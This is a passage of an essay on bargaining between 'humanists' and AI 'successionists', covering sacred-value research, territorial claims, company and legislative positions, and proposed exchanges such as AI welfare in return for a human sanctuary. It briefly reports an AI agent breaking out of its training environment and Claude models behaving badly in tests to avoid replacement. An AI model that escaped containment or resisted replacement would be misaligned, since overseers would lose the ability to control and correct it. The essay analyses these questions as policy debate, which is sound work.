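Humanists can negotiate with people whose view they think deserves no share, just as police negotiate with hostage-takers without condoning kidnapping. They could give peaceful successionists a share on principle, and bargain only as far as safety requires with anyone able and willing to cause extinction. Those bargains could still encourage imitators.

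### Putting a price on the sacred

Many people would refuse to bargain over human survival. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues define a *sacred value* as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members won't weigh it against ordinary goods. They add that people who merely consider such a trade may feel that they have betrayed the value.

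In one experiment, researchers asked 127 students from political groups about ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and about taboo ones, such as votes, organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, average outrage was 4.5 for the taboo purchases and 2.7 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo purchases, while liberals, conservatives and socialists did.

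In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on better equipment and salaries. In others, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and another dying boy. The table shows readers' average outrage at his decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
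|---|---|---|
| Spent the $1 million to save Johnny | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Used the $1 million for other hospital needs | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Chose between two dying boys | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Readers thought less of Robert if he hesitated over money, even when he went on to save Johnny, but they thought better of him if he hesitated between two lives. Negotiators who spent months publicly calculating how many galaxies humanity was worth might therefore cause outrage even if they refused every offer.

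These results don't suggest people would object to every bargain over survival. Readers liked Robert best when he promptly gave up a lot of money to save a child. Humanists who gave up distant galaxies to guarantee humanity's survival would be making the same kind of exchange. Accepting a greater risk of extinction in return for wealth would be the taboo trade. However, people who also held human control sacred would see a handover as giving up one sacred thing to save another.

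*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues, 2007) gives more direct evidence about bargaining in a real conflict. It surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of hypothetical peace deals, all of which required their own side to give up something important.

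In one deal, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. A third of the settlers read only this. Another third read that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. The rest read that Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which they held sacred.

Ginges and colleagues separated *moral absolutists*, who would never trade away the disputed thing however much their people gained, from others who opposed the deal but didn't rule out such a trade. The absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees. Adding a benefit to the deal made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against it, but made the other settlers and students less hostile. Some settlers read an offer with a non-monetary benefit, peace and prosperity free of war and terrorism, and it backfired in the same way.

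Absolutists became less hostile when the other side gave up something it held sacred. The odds of strongly supporting a violent response fell by three-quarters among settlers, and the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among Palestinian students. In an interview quoted in the study, the Hamas leader Ghazi Hamad asked for an Israeli apology for "our tragedy in 1948" before any talks about the right of return.

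The deals were imaginary, and people who were less angry about a deal might still have rejected it. Symbolic concessions also didn't make respondents noticeably more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal, so an apology may make people willing to negotiate, but they will still want enforcement.

Material benefits can help win over the wider public. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to assess 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both groups preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical gains, such as freedom of movement and prisoner releases, alongside access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. The two studies are compatible, because a benefit that pleases most of the public may enrage its most committed members,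 who are also the most likely to fight a deal.

Successionists should therefore not begin by offering cures and enormous wealth. They could start by acknowledging, without asking for anything in return, that people have a right to go on living and having children. This acknowledgement would mean most from someone who had called humans a bootloader for AI. Humanists could acknowledge that an AI able to suffer would not be mere property. Nobody has tested how the two camps would respond to such statements, which would probably do harm if obviously insincere.

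Ord suggests that a currency used only for moral services might make people less uncomfortable about trading sacred things for ordinary ones. The study by Ginges and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that promising peace could cause as much trouble as promising money.

Careful wording can also mislead. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade if someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. A successionist might describe extinction as a tragic choice between human lives and far more digital lives. This could persuade people, but it would be false if both could exist.

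### May AIs claim territory too?

Some humanists think people may keep their part of the universe simply because it is theirs. If they are right, humanists can negotiate without first winning the argument about whose lives are worth more.

But AIs and their makers could claim the same right, and the principle might then amount to letting the strongest take what they want. The principle currently favours humans because they already hold everything. A ban on aggression wouldn't fully solve the problem, because AIs might buy up Earth without attacking anyone.

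Humanists can accept that AIs have the same right and still limit what the right covers. People have a strong claim to the place where they live, because losing it would destroy their way of life, but a much weaker claim to a galaxy nobody has visited. Humans could therefore keep Earth without justifying themselves, but they couldn't claim every star on the same grounds. AIs with feelings could demand similar protection for the computers they run on. Granting it would be a large concession, because people own those computers and might want to use them for something else.

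A right to one's home doesn't determine who gets empty space. The philosopher John Locke thought that people could take unowned land if they left enough, and as good, for others. Under that rule, AIs could settle billions of galaxies but couldn't take the last ones humans might want, and humans would have to leave enough for AIs too. The two sides would still have to agree on how much was enough.

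They would also need a rule about sales. A foreigner who buys a house in France gets the house but no share of France's sovereignty. Humanity could keep sovereignty over Earth in a similar way, so that AIs couldn't gain control of the planet by buying up land. But the rule would have to bind humans as well as AIs, and some people would want to sell if the offer were good enough.

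## What could the two camps exchange today?

Humanists and successionists could bargain now over how fast companies develop AI, where research money goes, how the law treats AI systems and what developers train them to value. People already control these things, whereas a treaty dividing the galaxies would matter only once AI had become far more powerful. Small bargains now would also help each camp learn whether the other keeps its word.

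### What both camps already want

Both camps want to prevent obvious catastrophes from AI, as Moorhouse points out in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, though they may disagree deeply about what should come next.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander describes some of the things an AI successor might lack. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many individuals rather than one hive mind. He also considers whether they would be conscious, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy. An AI that wanted only paperclips would still study physics to build better paperclip machines, but it might never make music. A successionist who cares about these things has reason to reject many of the AIs that people could build.

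Working together to avoid a worthless successor isn't moral trade. Suppose a test that could expose an AI's hidden aims would cost $10 million and be worth $15 million to each camp. Either camp would pay for the whole test if necessary, though each would prefer the other to pay. They could split the bill, but that wouldn't depend on any difference in their moral views. If successionists demanded a concession from humanists for supporting the test, they would be asking for something in return for what they already wanted. The camps have more to trade over what should happen after an AI passes.

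### Where companies and governments stand

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

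In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They add that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). Supporters of handover, by contrast, would accept losing control to an AI that was reliably on humanity's side. Altman had told the New York Times earlier that month that giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

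Microsoft uses similar language. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Mustafa Suleyman leads a Microsoft team that aims to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that works for people.

Humanists may want more than statements. According to Vox, Altman once boasted to Verdon, the founder of e/acc, "you cannot outaccelerate me". He and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. But OpenAI says it has already accepted some delay. In September, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Altman and Brockman say this had "a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

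Some politicians want to go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, as Barrett reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

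These company leaders and politicians all take the humanist side on control in public. Successionists would have to offer them something they don't already have. The table lists three possible exchanges.

| Exchange | Successionists give | Humanists give | How to check | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay now for a decision later | Support for slower, safer development | A real process for considering succession, instead of a permanent ban | Tests of new models; a published timetable and criteria for the review | AI companies and governments |
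| AI welfare for a human sanctuary | A commitment to leave humans a permanent home | Support for research on AI welfare and for legal protections | Public budgets and laws; published training rules and tests of models | AI companies, campaign groups and legislators |
| Redirected lobbying money | Money meant for fighting limits on AI | Money meant for promoting limits on AI | A third party that holds the money; spending reports | Individual donors and campaign groups |

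### Delay now for a decision later

A permanent ban gives successionists no reason to cooperate. Humanists could instead propose a ban that lasts until AI systems meet certain conditions. A public body would then consider whether to allow some form of succession. In return, successionists would publicly support the ban, and those who work at AI companies would argue for it there.

Suppose a successionist is certain that a race would produce AI successors, but thinks there is only a 20% chance they would be worthy, and sees no value in unworthy ones. If development were slower and humans eventually allowed succession, the chance of worthy successors would rise to 60%. This successionist should support slower development if the chance that humans would allow succession is above one-third. Under a permanent ban, that chance might be 5%. The overall chance of a worthy successor would then be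 only 3%, so the successionist would do better to oppose the ban.

Successionists would therefore want evidence that the review was not just a way to stall them. Humanists could set its date and budget in advance and publish the tests that AIs would have to pass. Some of the tests could come from the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs to become better at philosophy than the best humans before they take over, and suggests asking professional philosophers to judge this and designing benchmarks for it. The blogger also proposes a period in which people consult AI on most important decisions before handing all of them over.

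The ban would need to cover more than building superintelligence, because AIs could gain power gradually. Bentham's Bulldog points out that even a gradual handover would involve some clear decisions, such as the decision to give AIs control of the legal system. The agreement could list those decisions and forbid them until the review.

Bentham's Bulldog might still hesitate to sign. The essay cautions against short-term efforts to prevent a handover, because they make it less likely that one will ever happen. A promised review would reduce this worry but not remove it, since a later Congress could cancel the review.

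A later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban, so humanists would give up less than they might think by accepting a review. Some humanists would still object that an official process made succession look respectable.

To check that companies were slowing down, the camps would need a shared measure of progress. A week before Altman and Brockman's statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). An inspector could test every company's models on the same unpublished text, but would first have to know which models existed. Perplexity also wouldn't show what goals a model had or whether it felt anything, so it could help enforce a delay, but the review would need other tests.

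The camps would also have to agree on when the delay should begin. One participant in the discussion thread favours an immediate pause, to give people time to make AIs better at philosophy and find safe ways to build AIs that are uncertain about ethics. Another replies that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with this work, and would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. Humanists who fear losing control before then would want to start sooner. Since successionists also want AIs that reason well about ethics, they might accept an earlier start if the agreement included money for that research.

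### AI welfare for a human sanctuary

Humanists could also offer to help protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. Companies have already taken some steps outside any bargain. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily itself, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them.

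In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement. Its answers included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had grown attached to a model. Anthropic then developed a standard procedure and published a support page.

Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept it available to paying subscribers and gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, planned to run for at least three months. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic reviews the essays but doesn't edit them.

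Humanists have their own reasons to support such measures. In some of Anthropic's tests, Claude models behaved badly to avoid being replaced when they had no other way to object. A model that expects the company to keep its weights may have less reason to resist. Humanists could therefore support cheap protections without asking for anything in return, and bargain only over those that are expensive or limit what people can do with AI.

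State legislatures are mostly moving against legal personhood for AI, which would let it have rights and duties, as a company does when it owns property. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI legal personhood, declare that it can't be conscious or include related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed such laws.

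Some sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood cite religion, and others want to protect children or stop companies from blaming their software for harm. Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, wants to stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, as James reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). Cody Maynard, who sponsored a bill in Oklahoma, thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed the bill 94 to 2.

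In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He thinks no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost suggests that legislators should have to renew such laws after ten years, or reconsider them if a scientific body reports a major change in the evidence.

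Humanists could offer to campaign for these changes. Successionists might value the offer, because *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* found almost no organised opposition to the bills. A humanist group that testified for an expiry date would probably be alone in doing so, and anyone could check that it had testified.

It could also ask legislators to fund research on AI consciousness. Rost fears that the laws will discourage such research even though they don't restrict it. He cites a 1996 rule that stopped a US health agency from promoting gun control. The rule didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%.

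Humanists could support AI welfare without supporting AI personhood. The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose might also help AIs gather wealth and power. Political rights would pose a larger problem for humanists, because digital minds could eventually outvote everyone else. Humanists could support long-term storage of model weights and limits on cruelty to AIs while opposing votes for them.

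Successionists would find it harder to deliver their side of a trade, because nobody today can guarantee humans a permanent home. Moorhouse doesn't expect binding treaties about space to hold. Successionists could instead help change what companies train their models to value. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such documents should commit AIs to following the true moral theory if there is one, and otherwise a reasonable compromise between theories. Humanists could accept that, provided the document also committed AIs to leaving humanity its home, even if they later found what seemed a better use for it.

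That would be a real concession from Bentham's Bulldog, who doesn't want AIs to lock in their present values without a strong reason. It would be easy to check whether a company had published the clause, but much harder to confirm that its models would obey it once they were powerful.

Humanists would also have to do most of their part first, but they could limit this risk by acting in stages. They might support research funding immediately, campaign for stronger legal protections once several companies had adopted the clause, and accept the most expensive protections only after outside testers had looked for signs that the models would ignore the clause. If the companies dropped the clause, humanists could stop campaigning, though they couldn't easily undo laws they had helped to pass.

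### Redirecting lobbying money

Donors from the two camps could agree to fund research instead of lobbying against each other, just as donors on opposite sides of the gun control debate might agree to give to Oxfam instead. Research on whether AIs are conscious would help humanists judge what they owe AI systems and help successionists judge whether a successor would be worth having. Both camps would also benefit from better ways of finding out what an AI wants.

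AI companies complicate a deal to stop opposing lobbying, because they lobby to protect their profits whatever successionists do. Suppose a successionist and a humanist each plan to spend $10 million on opposite sides of a campaign over limits on AI. They agree to give the whole $20 million to research instead, but companies replace 80% of what the successionist would have spent. The campaign for limits loses $10 million, while the campaign against them loses only $2 million. The humanist's side has a net loss of $8 million, so the humanist should accept only if a dollar of research does more than 40% as much good as a dollar of lobbying.

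They could avoid this by redirecting different amounts. If the successionist redirected $10 million and the humanist only $2 million, each campaign would lose $2 million and researchers would get $12 million. But the donors would have to agree on how much of the successionist's redirected money the companies were likely to replace, and the successionist would have reason to give a low estimate.

A third party could hold both donors' contributions and release them only when both had arrived. The donors could base their contributions on what each had spent on lobbying in earlier years, to discourage people from inventing lobbying plans just to be paid to drop them. Organisations that lobby Congress must file regular spending reports, which would make this spending easier to check. A donor who secretly paid for a campaign through someone else would still be difficult to detect.

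This exchange needs the fewest people to agree, since two donors could begin without a law or a company's permission. It would also have the smallest effect, because even a large research grant wouldn't slow AI development or protect a sanctuary. It could, however, help people design the tests that the other two exchanges require.

### Who could speak for each camp?

Successionists have no organisation that can make promises for them. Faggella can bring them together, but his guests disagreed about what they wanted, and some didn't call themselves successionists. To attend the New York symposium, Vox's reporter had to agree not to quote anyone by name except the keynote speakers. People who hide their views are unlikely to sign a public agreement. Carson's speech at the symposium brought the camps into contact, but it wasn't a negotiation, and neither he nor Faggella could have made commitments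 for anyone else.

A few individual successionists might still have a lot to offer. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people believe humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do hold very influential positions. In her interview with Jasmine Sun, Zershaaneh Qureshi discusses the related point that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may affect all of civilisation. A senior researcher who refused to work on a reckless project could therefore matter more than thousands of sympathisers.

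A successionist researcher who supported slower development might lose friends and influence at work. Sun reports that "doomer", meaning someone pessimistic about technology, has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Humanists would have to offer enough to make up for that loss. They would also need to check whether the researcher had kept the promise, which an employer's secrecy rules might prevent.

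Humanists are easier to find than successionists, but just as hard to bind to an agreement. Sanders addressed the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation held in Washington in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Such gatherings could produce spokespeople, but people in the movement have very different plans. Altman and Brockman of OpenAI want limits that can loosen, while Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban. A deal between successionists and one of these groups would not bind the other, so Sanders could still pursue his bill or OpenAI could still build AI.

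Elected humanists also have little reason to negotiate, because most voters want humans to stay in charge. A politician who promised to consider succession might lose votes and gain almost none. Some terms would be easier to defend, such as research funding or an expiry date for a law about AI consciousness, because legislators can point out that the science is unsettled. But if they had agreed to these terms as part of a bargain over succession, they should be honest with the public about it.

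Time may be the hardest constraint. If superintelligence is ten years away, campaigners could pass laws, test each other's honesty and improve the terms of a deal. If it is two years away, a legal review every ten years would come too late, and even a well-supported bill might not pass in time. Company policy can change faster. A company could add a clause on a human sanctuary to the document that guides its next model, and promise in the same announcement to pay for independent research on that model's welfare.
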